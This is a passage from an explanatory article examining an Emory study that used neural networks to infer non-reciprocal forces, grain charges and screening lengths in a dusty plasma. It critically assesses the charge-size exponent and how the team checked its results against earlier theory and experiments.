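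The error bars are similarly limited because they come from the spread among the ten versions of the model and, as Yu and colleagues note, leave out any bias that all ten share. Any two versions also shared eight of their nine training parts, so they would tend to agree more closely than models trained on separate experiments.

### From force curves to mass, charge and λ

The trained pair network gives a curve of force against distance for any two grains at any chosen heights, but it does not give their charges. To find the charges, the team set both grains to the same height and fitted the screened Coulomb formula, divided by the mass of the grain that feels the force, to the curves. They fitted every pair of grains in a run at once, using distances ρ from 0.3 to 1.2 millimetres. Each grain had its own mass, charge and screening length, and λ for a pair was the geometric mean of the two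 grains' screening lengths. Using the geometric mean has no basis in physical theory, but it let λ vary between pairs without adding a separate unknown for each one. With 15 grains, there are 45 unknowns and 210 force curves to determine them.

Setting the heights equal puts both grains in the same plasma, which a test of the charge rule requires. It should also make the forces between them equal and opposite, because each grain is then equally far from the other's wake. The two accelerations then differ only because the masses do, so their ratio gives the mass ratio. In one pair from the 15-grain run, the two curves coincided once the team multiplied one of them by 2.6, so one grain was 2.6 times as heavy as the other. The network's structure forces the curves to match only when two grains have the same size label, and these two had different labels.

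The fit cannot give absolute masses. The formula contains the product of two charges divided by a mass, so doubling every charge and quadrupling every mass would leave all the curves unchanged. To set the scale, the team required the grains with diameters around 12.8 micrometres to have an average mass of 1.65 nanograms, the manufacturer's figure. If that figure is slightly wrong, all the masses in a run are wrong by the same factor and all the charges by its square root, but the charge exponent p is unaffected.

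The screened Coulomb formula fits well, but Yu and colleagues point out small, regular departures from it. They expected these because the real force includes the wakes, which the formula leaves out. The fitted charge and λ are therefore the values that make a simplified formula match the force over a limited range of distances.

### How the team checked the result

The main check compares two estimates of each grain's mass. One comes from the pair forces, as above. The other comes from the drag network, through a standard result called Epstein's law. For these plastic spheres in argon it gives

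γ = 12.2P/d,

with the pressure P in pascals, the diameter d in micrometres and γ per second. At 1 pascal, γ is about 0.95 for a grain 12.8 micrometres across and 1.5 for one of 8 micrometres. The drag coefficient thus gives the diameter, and the diameter and the density of the plastic give the mass. This is a demanding test, since mass depends on the cube of the diameter: a 5 per cent error in drag becomes an error of about 15 per cent in mass.

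The two estimates agreed well across the 65 grains in the five runs and matched the sizes the team had measured under a microscope. This is good evidence that the networks separated drag from the forces between grains, but weaker evidence for the charges. The mass ratio of two grains comes from dividing one force by the other, which cancels both their charges and λ. An error that changed both forces by the same factor would not show up.

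Another check in Yu's thesis does involve the charges. A grain rests where the upward electric force equals its weight, and the frequency of its bobbing depends on how steeply that force changes with height. Yu used each grain's fitted mass and charge to calculate the electric field at its resting height and the slope of the field there. The slopes were consistent with how the field changed from one grain to the next, although the networks had no information about vertical forces. This supports the charges at the grains' resting heights, but not necessarily at the shared height used in the size comparison.

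The team also tested the whole method on a simulation, where they knew the right answers. It had 15 grains, whose diameters averaged 10 micrometres with a standard deviation of 1 micrometre. The grains moved in a slightly lopsided trap with a rotating force, gravity, drag and an electric field that changed with height. Each grain had a Debye length of 0.8 millimetres and a wake, represented by a cloud of positive charge beneath it. Charge was proportional to diameter at any given height and increased towards the electrode. The team chose settings that made the motion look like the real recordings, added tracking errors and trained the networks on the simulated data.

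For the simulated grains, the inferred forces were within 10 per cent of the true ones, and the masses agreed closely. The charges came out 5 to 10 per cent too low. The method also did not produce a false strong dependence on size, in either the charge exponent or λ. But the simulated grains satisfied the assumptions built into the networks, including that forces act strictly in pairs, so the test cannot show whether the method's assumptions hold in the chamber, only that it works when they do.

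The mass comparison and the field calculation used recordings the team already had, and the third check was a computer simulation. The team did not measure the charges again by a separate method. Emory News wrote that the researchers "verified their findings through experiments", and some later coverage mentions additional experiments.

### Did the grains really share a height?

The networks give a force for two grains at any height, including heights that the grains rarely reached. Figures published for the 15-grain run suggest that this matters. As examples, the team compared two small grains and two large ones at 0.03 millimetres on the height scale. The small grains floated at 0.23 millimetres on average, so they had to sink 0.20 millimetres to reach that height. The large ones averaged about 0.15 and 0.16 millimetres below zero, so they had to rise 0.18 to 0.19 millimetres.

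The typical vertical motion in that run was 0.12 millimetres. A steady oscillation of that size peaks 0.17 millimetres from its centre, so the grains would have reached the comparison height only on their larger swings. If their heights followed a bell curve, each grain would have been at or beyond that height about 5 or 6 per cent of the time. Any given pair of one small and one large grain would both have been there at the same time in about 0.3 per cent of the recording, or fewer than 30 of its 9,900 moments. These are rough calculations from published averages, but they indicate that the comparison relies on heights the grains rarely reached.

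The networks could also use evidence beyond those moments by combining many pairs, because grains of intermediate size floated in between and the pair force changes smoothly with size and height. Yu was stricter when calculating how charge changes with height in the thesis, and counted a grain at a given height only if that height was between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the grain's own motion. For a typical motion of 0.12 millimetres, those limits are about 0.20 millimetres either side of the average, which is where the example grains are. Heavier grains also bob less than lighter ones, so the large grains may well have failed this test, but the fit that produced the charge exponents included every pair.

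An error here would probably make the charge exponent too high. Charge increases towards the electrode, and large grains float low, so if the pair network corrected too little for height, it would treat some of the extra charge as an effect of size. The force doubles over 0.2 millimetres of height, which implies roughly 40 per cent more charge on each grain. Missing a correction of that size between grains of 8 and 12.8 micrometres would raise the exponent by about 0.25. The mass check could not reveal this error, because both forces in a pair would change together. R² would not reveal it either, because the test data rarely include those heights.

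The simulation provides some reassurance that the networks can correct for height. In it, the light and heavy grains that the team compared rested at heights about 0.31 millimetres apart, slightly less than the 0.39 millimetres in the experiment. The charges on these grains follow an exponent of about 0.6 at their resting heights, but the networks recovered an exponent of 0.31 at equal height, close to the true value of one third. The correction was easier in the simulation, though, because charge changed with height only about half as steeply as in the real sheath. The result also depends on how far the simulated grains bobbed.

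The 18-grain run is more worrying because its grains' typical vertical motion was only 0.033 millimetres. The simulation's equations place grains of 9.46 and 12.8 micrometres about 0.27 millimetres apart, eight times that distance. This estimate is probably not far off, since the same equations give 0.38 millimetres for the sizes in the 15-grain run, very close to the measured gap. The higher pressure may have brought the two sizes closer together, but even at half the distance, each grain would have had to move two standard deviations from its average height to meet the other. The pair network was therefore probably extrapolating when it compared them. This run has the highest R², pressure and charge exponent of the five.

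## Are the one-sided forces between grains a new discovery?

No, theorists predicted in the 1990s that two grains at different heights in a sheath would exert unequal forces on each other, and experimenters had measured the effect by 1999. Yu and colleagues added a detailed measurement of how the horizontal force changes with the distance between two grains and the height of each.

The team does not claim to have discovered these forces. They write in the 2024 preprint that they "verified theoretical predictions" of them, and they use "discovered" only for their findings on charge and screening length. Nemenman told Emory News that the phenomenon was "expected by some" and that the precise approximation for it is new. But the release describes the study as revealing "surprising new twists on the non-reciprocal forces", so a reader could easily mistake the forces themselves for the discovery.

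### Why the forces are unequal

Physicists often model the ion wake as a virtual positive charge below each grain. Ivlev, Bartnick and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Mechanics where Newton's Third Law is Broken*, describe a simple version in which each grain has a charge −Q and a smaller charge +q sits a fixed distance δ directly beneath it. The plasma shields both charges. The force on a grain is the repulsion from its neighbour minus the pull of the neighbour's wake.

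Suppose two grains are a horizontal distance ρ apart and one floats higher by H. The distance from the lower grain to the upper grain's wake is

√(ρ² + (H − δ)²),

while the distance from the upper grain to the lower grain's wake is

√(ρ² + (H + δ)²).

The lower grain is always closer to its neighbour's wake, so the attraction on it is stronger. The table shows the effect for two grains 0.3 millimetres apart horizontally, each with a wake 0.3 millimetres below it that has half as much charge as the grain. These are round numbers for illustration, and the calculation ignores shielding. A force of 1 is the repulsion between the same two grains at equal height without wakes, and a negative force is an attraction.

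| Height difference (mm) | Horizontal force on upper grain | Horizontal force on lower grain |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.15 |

A difference in charge between the grains would not cause this imbalance. If each wake's charge is proportional to its grain's charge, every force in the model contains the product of the two grains' charges. Extra charge on one grain then strengthens the forces on both by the same factor.

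With a height difference of 0.30 millimetres, the lower grain moves towards the upper one while the upper one moves away. Both forces point the same way, so the pair would speed up sideways. Newton's third law seems to fail only because the calculation leaves out the force on the ions. The lower grain pulls on the ions in the upper grain's wake exactly as hard as they pull on it, but those ions are not attached to the upper grain. At 2 kilometres a second, they cross 0.3 millimetres in less than a millionth of a second and carry the momentum away, and new ions replace them. Ivlev and colleagues write that the law holds for the complete "particles-plus-environment" system. The energy the pair gains comes from the electric field that drives the ions, and so from the power supply.

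Two grains at the same height repel each other with equal and opposite horizontal forces, but their vertical forces do not balance because each grain's wake pulls the other grain downwards. The Emory networks infer only horizontal forces, so they could not detect this.

### Earlier theory and experiments

Grains in a sheath often line up in vertical columns, which they would not do if they only repelled one another. An early explanation dates from 1995. Vladimirov and Nambu, in *Collective mechanism for attraction of charged particulates in plasmas with finite flows*, a short account of their theory, considered grains at rest in a stream of ions that moves faster than sound waves in the plasma. They calculated that the potential at a distance z directly downstream of a grain with charge q varies as

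(q/z) cos(z/L), with L = λ√(M² − 1).

Here λ is the Debye length of the electrons and M is the ions' speed divided by the speed of sound. Wherever the cosine is negative, the potential has the opposite sign to the grain's charge, so it attracts other grains of the same kind. For ions at 1.2 times the speed of sound, the first attractive region starts about one Debye length below the grain.

In 1996 a group that included A. Melzer simulated the paths of individual ions through the sheath. Positive charge built up below each grain, which made the forces between layers of grains attractive and non-reciprocal. The simulations explained the columns and why their grains began to oscillate when the gas pressure dropped below a certain value. Ivlev and colleagues cite this work as a source for the virtual-charge model.

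Melzer's group tested the prediction directly in 1999 by moving the grains of a vertical pair with a laser. The attraction acted on only one grain, and the researchers could switch the net force between attraction and repulsion. *Experiments on particle-particle interactions in dusty plasma crystals*, a conference paper from the University of Kiel, reports, as the Emory team later did, that grains in the same horizontal plane repel each other with a screened Coulomb force, while grains at different heights have a non-reciprocal attraction.

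Hebner and Riley (2003) had also measured how the wake varies. In *Attractive Interactions Between Negatively Charged Dust Particles in a Plasma*, they collided grains of different masses at low energy and worked out the attractive and repulsive parts of the force from the grains' paths. They measured the strength and structure of the wake's potential at different gas pressures and grain spacings. The Emory map of the forces therefore had a predecessor, though the earlier work relied on collisions in a deliberately simple arrangement.

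Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Non-perturbative experiments on plasma-mediated particle interaction and the ion wake potential*, studied one grain floating directly above another. The upper grain's horizontal effect on the lower one was about five times as strong as the reverse, which agreed with simulations. They also confirmed that the lower grain loses some of its negative charge in the upper grain's wake. The simple virtual-charge model leaves this out, because it changes the force between the grains but not their charges.

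Ivlev and colleagues looked at what unequal forces do to a large number of grains. Suppose the horizontal force on an upper grain is (1 + Δ)F and the force on a lower grain is −(1 − Δ)F, where Δ measures the imbalance. Newton's second law gives

m₁a₁ = (1 + Δ)F and m₂a₂ = −(1 − Δ)F.

Dividing each equation by its bracket makes the forces equal and opposite, but changes the masses to m₁/(1 + Δ) and m₂/(1 − Δ). Grains with these adjusted masses would share kinetic energy equally, as the molecules in a mixture of gases do. The real kinetic energies must then differ:

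T₁/T₂ = (1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ).

T is the temperature of the grains' random motion, not of the plastic itself. The upper grains should therefore move more energetically than the lower ones, and the difference should increase with the gap between the layers.

To test this, the researchers floated two kinds of plastic sphere, 9.19 and 11.36 micrometres wide, in argon at 0.68 pascals. The larger ones were made of a less dense plastic so that the two layers would be close together. The results matched both predictions. With the layers 0.11 millimetres apart, the upper grains were at about 1,250 kelvin and the lower ones at 1,100. At 0.15 millimetres, the temperatures were 1,350 and 1,000.

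The formula gives a force on the upper grains about 14 per cent larger than on the lower ones in the first case and 35 per cent larger in the second. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that Δ is the same at every distance. In the virtual-charge model, Δ is proportional to Hδ/ρ² when the height difference is small, so it drops to a quarter when the grains are twice as far apart. The researchers widened the gap by lowering the power, which would also have changed the plasma.

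### What the neural networks found

The clearest example from Yu and colleagues is a pair of small, almost identical grains in the 15-grain run. With one grain 0.15 millimetres above the other, the horizontal forces on them differed clearly when they were less than 0.6 millimetres apart. At the shortest distance shown, the force on the upper grain was about twice the force on the lower one. With a height difference of 0.30 millimetres, the lower grain was attracted to the upper one. The illustrative model above gives a ratio of 1.8 at the smaller height difference and attraction at the larger height difference, so a virtual charge can account for the overall pattern.

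Nemenman gave Emory News a simpler description, saying that a leading grain attracts the trailing one, while the trailing grain always repels the leader. That fits the pair at the larger height difference, but at the smaller difference the grains repel each other, and the lower grain is repelled less strongly.

The ratio of two is well supported. The team did not build a wake into the networks, which could just as easily have learned equal forces. The heights in this example were within 0.08 millimetres of the grains' average height, and the typical vertical motion in the run was 0.12 millimetres, so the grains would often have been at both heights. The attraction is less certain because it requires the lower grain to be 0.18 millimetres below its average height while the upper one is 0.12 millimetres above, but it agrees with the earlier theory and experiments.

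The two forces matched when the grains were at equal heights. That means little for grains with almost the same size label. But after the correction for mass, the force curves also coincided for the two grains with a mass ratio of 2.6, and nothing in the networks required them to.

The ratio of two does not conflict with the ratio of five that Qiao and colleagues measured or the smaller imbalances in the two-layer experiment. Qiao's grains were directly above one another, where the wake has the most effect, while neighbours within each of Ivlev's layers were about 0.9 millimetres apart. A strong magnetic field can also weaken the wake's attraction, but in *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters*, a later paper from Burton's laboratory, Shu, Li and colleagues (2026) judge the Emory magnet's field to be well below the strength needed.

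The Emory study's main advance is that its networks can use one recording of a moving cloud to estimate the horizontal force between any two of its grains over a range of distances and heights, even if the grains differ in size. Earlier experiments mostly used isolated pairs or treated all grains of one kind as identical. Howe and colleagues, who work at other universities, cite the Emory study alongside other experiments on non-reciprocal forces.

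The "precise approximation" is a trained network, however, not a compact formula. The team fitted the screened Coulomb formula only to grains at equal heights, where the horizontal forces between them are equal and opposite. To get the measured force between grains at different heights, researchers have to use the network. They can retrain it, since the team has published its code and all five sets of grain paths.

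### How the force changes with height

The networks also measured how the repulsion between two grains changes when both move up or down together. For the same small pair, 0.5 millimetres apart, the force was nearly constant in the upper part of the range. Lower down, it more than doubled over 0.2 millimetres. Yu and colleagues interpret the start of this rise as the edge of the sheath. Above that edge, the plasma should be nearly uniform, so a grain's charge should hardly change.

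The rise in charge was not new either, and the Emory grains were probably still above the peak that Douglass and colleagues found in their model. The new measurement locates the edge of the sheath from the grains' horizontal motion, without a probe that would disturb the plasma.

This change with height links vertical and horizontal motion. When a cluster bobs downwards, its grains gain charge and repel each other more strongly. The change does not itself make the forces unequal, since it affects both grains.

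### Clusters that melt by themselves

In February 2026 Burton's laboratory reported that this link, combined with the ion wakes, can make small clusters of grains melt repeatedly. Shu and colleagues filmed clusters of 2, 3, 7 and 18 nearly identical grains in argon at 0.5 to 1 pascal. Most of the time, each cluster rotated as a rigid crystal. But occasionally, with no change to the equipment, the grains began to swing in and out, their kinetic energy rose sharply and the crystal broke apart. Drag from the gas then slowed the grains until the crystal formed again. These bursts were typically tens of seconds apart.

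The three-grain cluster shows how a burst starts. Its grains moved in and out together 7.42 times a second, a motion called breathing, while the whole cluster bobbed up and down about twice as often, 14.57 times a second. Each bob changes the grains' charges and therefore the repulsion between them. Changing the repulsion twice per breathing cycle can make the breathing grow, much as a child on a swing goes higher by bending and straightening their legs twice per swing.

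Normally this growth would soon stop, because larger swings have a different frequency and fall out of step with the bobbing. The wakes keep it going by letting the breathing strengthen the bobbing, which then strengthens the breathing further. When the grains move closer together, the wakes of neighbouring grains pull each one down more strongly, so the whole cluster gets a downward tug. Equal and opposite forces could not do this, since they would cancel across the cluster.

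Shu and colleagues describe this loop with two equations, one for the breathing x₁ and one for the bobbing x₂:

ẍ₁ + γẋ₁ + ω₁²(1 + εx₂)x₁ = 0

ẍ₂ + γẋ₂ + ω₂²x₂ = a cos(ω₂t) + f₁x₁ + f₂x₁².

The constants ω₁ and ω₂ set the two natural frequencies, γ is the drag, and ε is the effect of height on the breathing. The term with a represents disturbances from the plasma, and the last two terms represent the force from the wakes. Squaring an oscillation doubles its frequency, so the term f₂x₁² pushes the cluster at almost exactly its bobbing frequency. The breathing then grows faster the larger it gets. The term f₁x₁ also makes the cluster bob slightly at the breathing frequency, which is about half its usual bobbing frequency.

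This slower bobbing is the main experimental evidence for the wakes' role, and the team found it in the recordings of the 2-, 3- and 7-grain clusters. Researchers can't switch off the wakes in a real sheath, so the team compared simulations without wakes to simulations that represented each wake as a virtual positive charge. The simulated three-grain cluster melted in sudden bursts and showed the slower bobbing when wakes were included. Without them, the slower bobbing was absent, and the cluster melted only when the team added so much random shaking that the grains bobbed further than real ones do.

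In simulations without wakes, stronger shaking only made the cluster hotter, and its energies followed the same distribution as those of molecules in a warm gas. With wakes, the cluster spent most of its time at low energy but occasionally reached very high energies, as it did in the experiment.

The explanation does not cover the 18-grain cluster. Its inner grains moved in while the outer ones moved out, so there was no combined downward tug and no slower bobbing. The cluster still melted, but less violently. The laboratory had earlier seen clouds of hundreds of grains switch between a crystal and a gas-like state. In those clouds, differences in grain size were enough to start the melting without non-reciprocal forces.

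## Does a grain's charge grow in proportion to its radius?

In the Emory run at the lowest gas pressure, charge grew roughly in proportion to radius, as OML theory predicts. At higher pressures it grew faster. Yu and colleagues compared the grains in each run at one shared height and fitted the exponent p in q ∝ mᵖ, where q is charge and m is mass. If charge is proportional to radius, p is 1/3. The fitted exponents ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 across the five runs and rose with pressure.

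The value of 0.30 therefore comes from the 15-grain run at 0.75 pascals, and 0.80 comes from the 18-grain run at 1.20 pascals. The other three runs, all at 1 pascal, gave values in between. Yu notes in the thesis that the results for two of them, the 9-grain and 10-grain runs, coincide. ScienceBlog's *AI Reveals Hidden Physics in Cosmic Dust* gives the same range for the journal article as the preprints do.

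*Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, a 2023 conference abstract by Yu, Burton and colleagues, reported a "new scaling law" with a single exponent of 0.74. By April 2025 the team was reporting a range of exponents that "contrasts with the simplest assumptions" about charging. The later claim is more modest, because an exponent that changes from run to run doesn't give other researchers a number to replace the old rule, as a fixed 0.74 could have.

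### What the exponents mean for two real grains

In terms of a grain's diameter d, q ∝ mᵖ becomes q ∝ d³ᵖ. The Emory exponents correspond to powers of the diameter from 0.9 to 2.4. A power of 2 would give every grain the same charge per unit of surface area, so at 2.4 larger grains have more charge per unit of area than smaller ones.

The 18-grain run included spheres 9.46 micrometres wide alongside larger ones. A 12.8-micrometre sphere is 1.35 times as wide and 2.48 times as heavy as a 9.46-micrometre one. If the two are at the same height and the smaller one carries 10,000 electrons, which gives it a voltage of −3.0 volts, the exponent determines the charge and voltage of the larger one.

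| Charge exponent p | Power of diameter | Charge relative to smaller grain | Electrons on larger grain | Voltage of larger grain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.30 | 0.9 | 1.31 | 13,100 | −3.0 |
| 1/3 (OML theory) | 1.0 | 1.35 | 13,500 | −3.0 |
| 0.74 | 2.2 | 1.96 | 19,600 | −4.4 |
| 0.80 | 2.4 | 2.07 | 20,700 | −4.6 |

With an exponent of 0.80, the larger grain has about 50 per cent more charge than OML theory predicts. Ignoring shielding, two such grains would repel each other 4.3 times as strongly as two of the smaller ones, compared with 1.8 times under OML theory. With an exponent of 0.30, the larger grain's charge differs from the OML prediction by only 3 per cent, which is less than the error in the team's method. The 15-grain run therefore agrees with OML theory, and only the runs at higher pressure give evidence against the charge rule.

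Even if the exponent of 0.80 is correct, it can apply only to a narrow range of sizes. A grain's voltage is proportional to q/d, so the voltage would grow as d¹·⁴. A grain ten times as wide as the larger one in the table would have a voltage more negative than −100 volts. Electrons with a temperature of 1.4 electronvolts could not charge it that far, because almost none would have enough energy to reach it.

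### Evidence that the effect is real

In the team's simulation, the method gave an exponent of 0.31 when the true value was 1/3, which is the main evidence that it does not exaggerate the exponent. It also gave charges that were 5 to 10 per cent too low. In one example, the fitted strength of the force was 14 per cent below the true value. Since that strength depends on the product of two charges, each charge was about 7 per cent too low.

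These errors are much smaller than the 50 per cent excess in the example above. An error shared by every grain would not affect the exponent, because it would cancel when one charge is divided by another. To turn a true exponent of 1/3 into 0.80, the method would have to overestimate the larger grain's charge by about half relative to the smaller one's.

The ion wakes are also unlikely to cause such a large error. Yu and colleagues argue that leaving them out of the fit hardly matters when grains are very close together, but their fits start at a separation of 0.3 millimetres, where a wake could still be important. In the illustrative wake model used earlier, the wakes reduce the force at that distance by 18 per cent. Even if the small grains had wakes like these and the large ones had none, the ratio of their charges would be wrong by only about 10 per cent.

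### Does the exponent depend on gas pressure?

The trend with pressure is based on only three pressures, and the team repeated the experiment at only one of them. Yu and colleagues write that the number of grains and the plasma conditions also differed between runs, and the mix of grain sizes did too. Yu concludes in the thesis that "more data is needed" to establish how the exponent depends on pressure.

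The trend cannot stay linear far beyond the measured pressures. Between the lowest and highest of them, the exponent rose by 0.5 while the pressure rose by 0.45 pascals. At that rate, the exponent would be zero near 0.5 pascals and 1 near 1.4 pascals, both roughly within the chamber's operating range. An exponent of zero would mean that grains of every size had the same charge, while an exponent of 1 would make charge proportional to mass, so the same electric field could hold up any grain and all sizes would float at the same height.

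Emory News instead describes the relationship as depending on the plasma's "density and temperature". The team compared the exponents with gas pressure, which can affect both, and did not vary density and temperature separately, so its five runs cannot show which one matters. In OML theory, changing either one affects the charges but not the exponent.

### Why the highest exponent is the least certain

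The exponent of 0.80 comes from the 18-grain run, where the grains moved so little vertically that the pair network was probably extrapolating when it compared the two sizes. The averaging that kept the team from inferring vertical forces also made it even harder for the network to learn how charge changes with height. With the team's weight function, bobbing steadily 25 times a second changes the averaged force by only about 3 per cent as much as it changes the instantaneous force. In the 18-grain run, the remaining signal would be well under 1 per cent of the force between two grains. The network could also learn from slower changes in height, if the grains made any. The method still worked on simulated grains that bobbed at about the same frequency, so a faint signal can be enough. However, the team describes only one simulation and did not report how far its grains bobbed.

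A rough calculation gives the exponent that would appear if the network failed to correct for height at all in the 18-grain run. If charge is proportional to diameter, grains of the two sizes should rest about 0.27 millimetres apart in height. At the rate measured in the 15-grain run, a grain's charge would grow by about 60 per cent over that distance. A larger grain at its resting height would then have 1.35 × 1.6, or about 2.2, times the charge of a smaller grain at its own. An exponent of 0.80 gives a ratio of 2.07. With the more gradual change in charge that the team used in its simulation, the ratio would be about 1.8 and the apparent exponent about 0.6.

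A missed correction could therefore produce most or all of the excess charge, but the runs at 1 pascal provide some evidence against this explanation. The typical vertical motion was 0.060 millimetres in the 9-grain run and 0.10 millimetres in the 10-grain run, yet the exponents matched. If too little vertical motion were the only cause of a high exponent, the 9-grain run should have had a higher one. But these are only two runs, and differences in grain size or plasma conditions could have hidden the effect.

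To relate charge to height, the thesis uses only grains that regularly visited a given height. Yu estimated that this might cause an error of less than 5 per cent. The estimate is reassuring for those grains, but not for a grain that rarely reached the height at which the team compared it with others.

### A check using the grains' resting heights

Another way to estimate the exponent uses only the grains' masses, their resting heights and the frequency at which they bob, without using the force between grains.

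Suppose the charge on every grain changes with height z in the same way, so that q = mᵖc(z). At rest, the upward electric force qE equals the weight mg, where E is the strength of the electric field and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing by mᵖ and taking logarithms gives

ln[c(z)E(z)] = ln g + (1 − p) ln m.

The frequency of a grain's bobbing shows how quickly the left side changes with height. If ω is 2π times the number of bobs per second, the left side falls by ω²/g for each unit of height. Two grains with masses m₁ and m₂ should therefore rest a distance

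Δz = (g/ω²)(1 − p) ln(m₂/m₁)

apart, as long as ω is about the same for both.

For a grain that bobs 25 times a second, g/ω² is 0.40 millimetres. In the 15-grain run, the small and large grains the team used as examples rested 0.39 millimetres apart. If their diameters were 8 and 12.8 micrometres, the larger ones were 4.1 times as heavy, and the formula gives an exponent of about 0.31. An error of one bob per second in the frequency would change the exponent to 0.25 or 0.36. The result agrees with the 0.30 from the neural networks and the 1/3 from OML theory, which is good evidence that the old rule held at least approximately in that run.

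The same calculation could test the value of 0.80. For spheres of 9.46 and 12.8 micrometres bobbing at the same frequency, the formula gives a gap of 0.24 millimetres if p is 1/3, but only 0.07 millimetres if p is 0.80, because the larger grain's extra charge would make it float almost as high as the smaller one. The team's published grain paths include the heights needed for this test. If the gap is close to 0.07 millimetres, the two sizes were near enough for the network to compare them without much extrapolation, and the high exponent is probably real. If it is close to 0.24 millimetres, the exponent conflicts with the balance between the grains' weight and the electric force.

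### Other measurements of charge and size

Earlier measurements in Burton's laboratory do not seem to show such a steep rise. The laboratory's 2022 measurements on pairs of equal grains agreed well with OML theory, which predicted at most 26,000 electrons on a grain of 12.8 micrometres. With an exponent of 0.80, those grains should have carried at least 34,000 electrons, not counting the extra charge they would gain by floating lower. However, the experiments did not put the two sizes in the same cloud, so they do not test the rule directly.

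Without a correction for height, an older rotating-electrode experiment that Douglass and colleagues analysed gives an exponent of 0.74, the same value that the Emory team announced in 2023. The match is probably a coincidence, but it suggests that an uncorrected height difference can produce an exponent this large.

The model by Douglass and colleagues shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Its true exponent is 1/3, but when each grain rests at its own height, at a driving voltage of 100 volts and a gas pressure of 20 pascals, the apparent exponent is 0.43 between 12 and 16 micrometres and 0.36 between 16 and 20 micrometres. Raising the voltage from 90 to 110 volts increases the apparent exponent between 12 and 20 micrometres only from 0.39 to 0.40. None of the model's exponents are near 0.80, but it could not handle pressures as low as Emory's.

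Bronold and colleagues compared their charging model with measurements on plastic grains of several sizes in an argon sheath, at 6.67 and 13.34 pascals. They tried to account for height by reducing the number of electrons according to where each size floated. The model matched the charges on the smaller grains but failed above 10 micrometres, which they attributed to their simplified treatment of the electrons near the electrode. Even with this correction, then, the effect of size is hard to separate from that of height.

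Yu argues in the thesis that direct measurements of charge are accurate only to within a factor of ten, partly because a probe disturbs the plasma around it. Yu cites one experiment that found charges of around 10,000 electrons and another that found between 273 and 2,519. These figures come from different experiments, so some of the difference may be real. Absolute accuracy is less important for the size rule, because an experiment that gets every charge wrong by the same factor can still measure the exponent correctly, provided it compares the grains under the same conditions.

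### What could make charge rise faster than radius?

Yu and colleagues write that the origin of the discrepancy "remains unclear". They find it surprising partly because, as Yu argues in the thesis, OML theory should work best for small grains in a thin gas. The effect is also large. In the example above, the larger grain is 1.6 volts more negative than the smaller one. With electrons at 1.4 electronvolts, that reduces the flow of electrons onto each unit of its surface to about a third of the smaller grain's, while the stronger attraction brings in 40 to 50 per cent more ions. To stay at that voltage, the larger grain would need four to five times as many electrons supplied per ion as a slightly smaller grain at the same height.

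Collisions between ions and gas atoms do not seem to explain the change, although they become more frequent as pressure rises. They should push the exponent below 1/3, and their effect looks too small to produce a fourfold or fivefold change. Going from 0.75 to 1.20 pascals makes collisions 60 per cent more frequent, and the standard correction raises the ion current by only about 40 per cent at 1 pascal.

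Ion flow and the shortage of electrons in the sheath can change a grain's charge much more, but neither adds a length scale to the standard theory. They could make the exponent seem higher only if the grains were compared at different heights.

The explanation based on extra electrons from the electrode has a similar limitation. *The origin of large amplitude oscillations of dust particles in a plasma sheath* uses measurements at 0.61 pascals to suggest that these electrons could raise the electron temperature in the sheath. But hotter electrons would make both small and large grains more negative, and the proposed effect applies to low pressures, whereas the Emory exponent was highest at the highest pressure.

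The wakes of neighbouring grains would probably lower the exponent. Heavy grains float lower, so they are more likely to sit in another grain's wake and lose some of their negative charge there.

The magnet under the cloud could in principle also break the proportionality between charge and radius, because its field makes electrons move in circles. At 0.04 tesla, the circles have a radius of roughly 0.1 millimetres, about eight times the width of the largest grains, so the field should have little effect on how electrons reach the grains. Any effect would tend to restrict the flow of electrons to larger grains more than to smaller ones, which would again lower the exponent.

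None of these effects explains an exponent of 0.80 for grains that really are at the same height. Either the comparison did not fully remove the effect of height, or the larger grains collect more electrons or fewer ions through some process that these theories leave out. Experimenters could test these explanations by putting the same two sizes in one cloud, changing only the gas pressure, and making the grains bob far enough for their heights to overlap.

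## Does the range of the force depend on the size of the grains?

In the Emory measurements, the force between large grains faded more slowly with distance than the force between small ones. Under the standard formula, the Debye length depends only on the plasma, so the force should have had the same range for all pairs of grains at the same height. Yu and colleagues think the ion wakes below the grains changed the shape of the force, and do not conclude that grain size changes the Debye length.

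The clearest example comes from the 15-grain run, where the effective screening length λ differed by almost a factor of three between a pair of small grains and a pair of large ones at the same height. A single λ for the whole cloud did not fit the force curves well, so the team had to let it vary from pair to pair.

A little higher in the sheath, at 0.15 millimetres on the team's height scale, the effect of size looks weaker. There, λ was 0.42 millimetres between two small grains and 0.48 millimetres between one of them and a grain 2.6 times as heavy. If a pair's λ is the geometric mean of the two grains' own values, as the team assumes in its fits, the heavier grain's λ was about 0.55 millimetres. That is 30 per cent longer than the small grains' λ, for a grain about 1.4 times as wide. At that rate, the largest grains in the run would have a λ about 1.5 times that of the smallest, so either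 the effect of size changes steeply with height or the factor of three is too large.

### What a longer λ does to the force

Suppose λ is 0.4 millimetres for one pair of grains and 1.2 millimetres for another, and all four grains carry the same charge. The table uses the screened Coulomb formula to show how much of the force between bare charges remains after shielding.

| Distance (mm) | Force remaining, λ = 0.4 mm | Force remaining, λ = 1.2 mm | Ratio of the forces |
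|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 83% | 97% | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 56% | 91% | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 80% | 2.8 |
| 1.2 | 20% | 74% | 3.7 |

At 0.3 millimetres the two forces differ by less than 20 per cent, but at 1 millimetre one is almost three times as strong as the other. Large grains also carry more charge, which makes their force stronger at every distance. The team needed force curves over a wide range of distances to separate the two effects.

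The fitted charges depend much less on λ. If the team had wrongly used 0.4 instead of 1.2 millimetres for the large grains, matching the force at 0.3 millimetres would have required only about 8 per cent more charge on each grain. That would raise the charge exponent between the smallest and largest grains by about 0.06, which is small compared with the range of 0.30 to 0.80 the team found.

### Why λ above 1.2 millimetres is uncertain

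Yu and colleagues trust their force curves only up to a separation of 1.2 millimetres. If λ is longer than that, shielding removes at most about a quarter of the force anywhere in the usable range, and the exact value of λ makes little difference to the curve.

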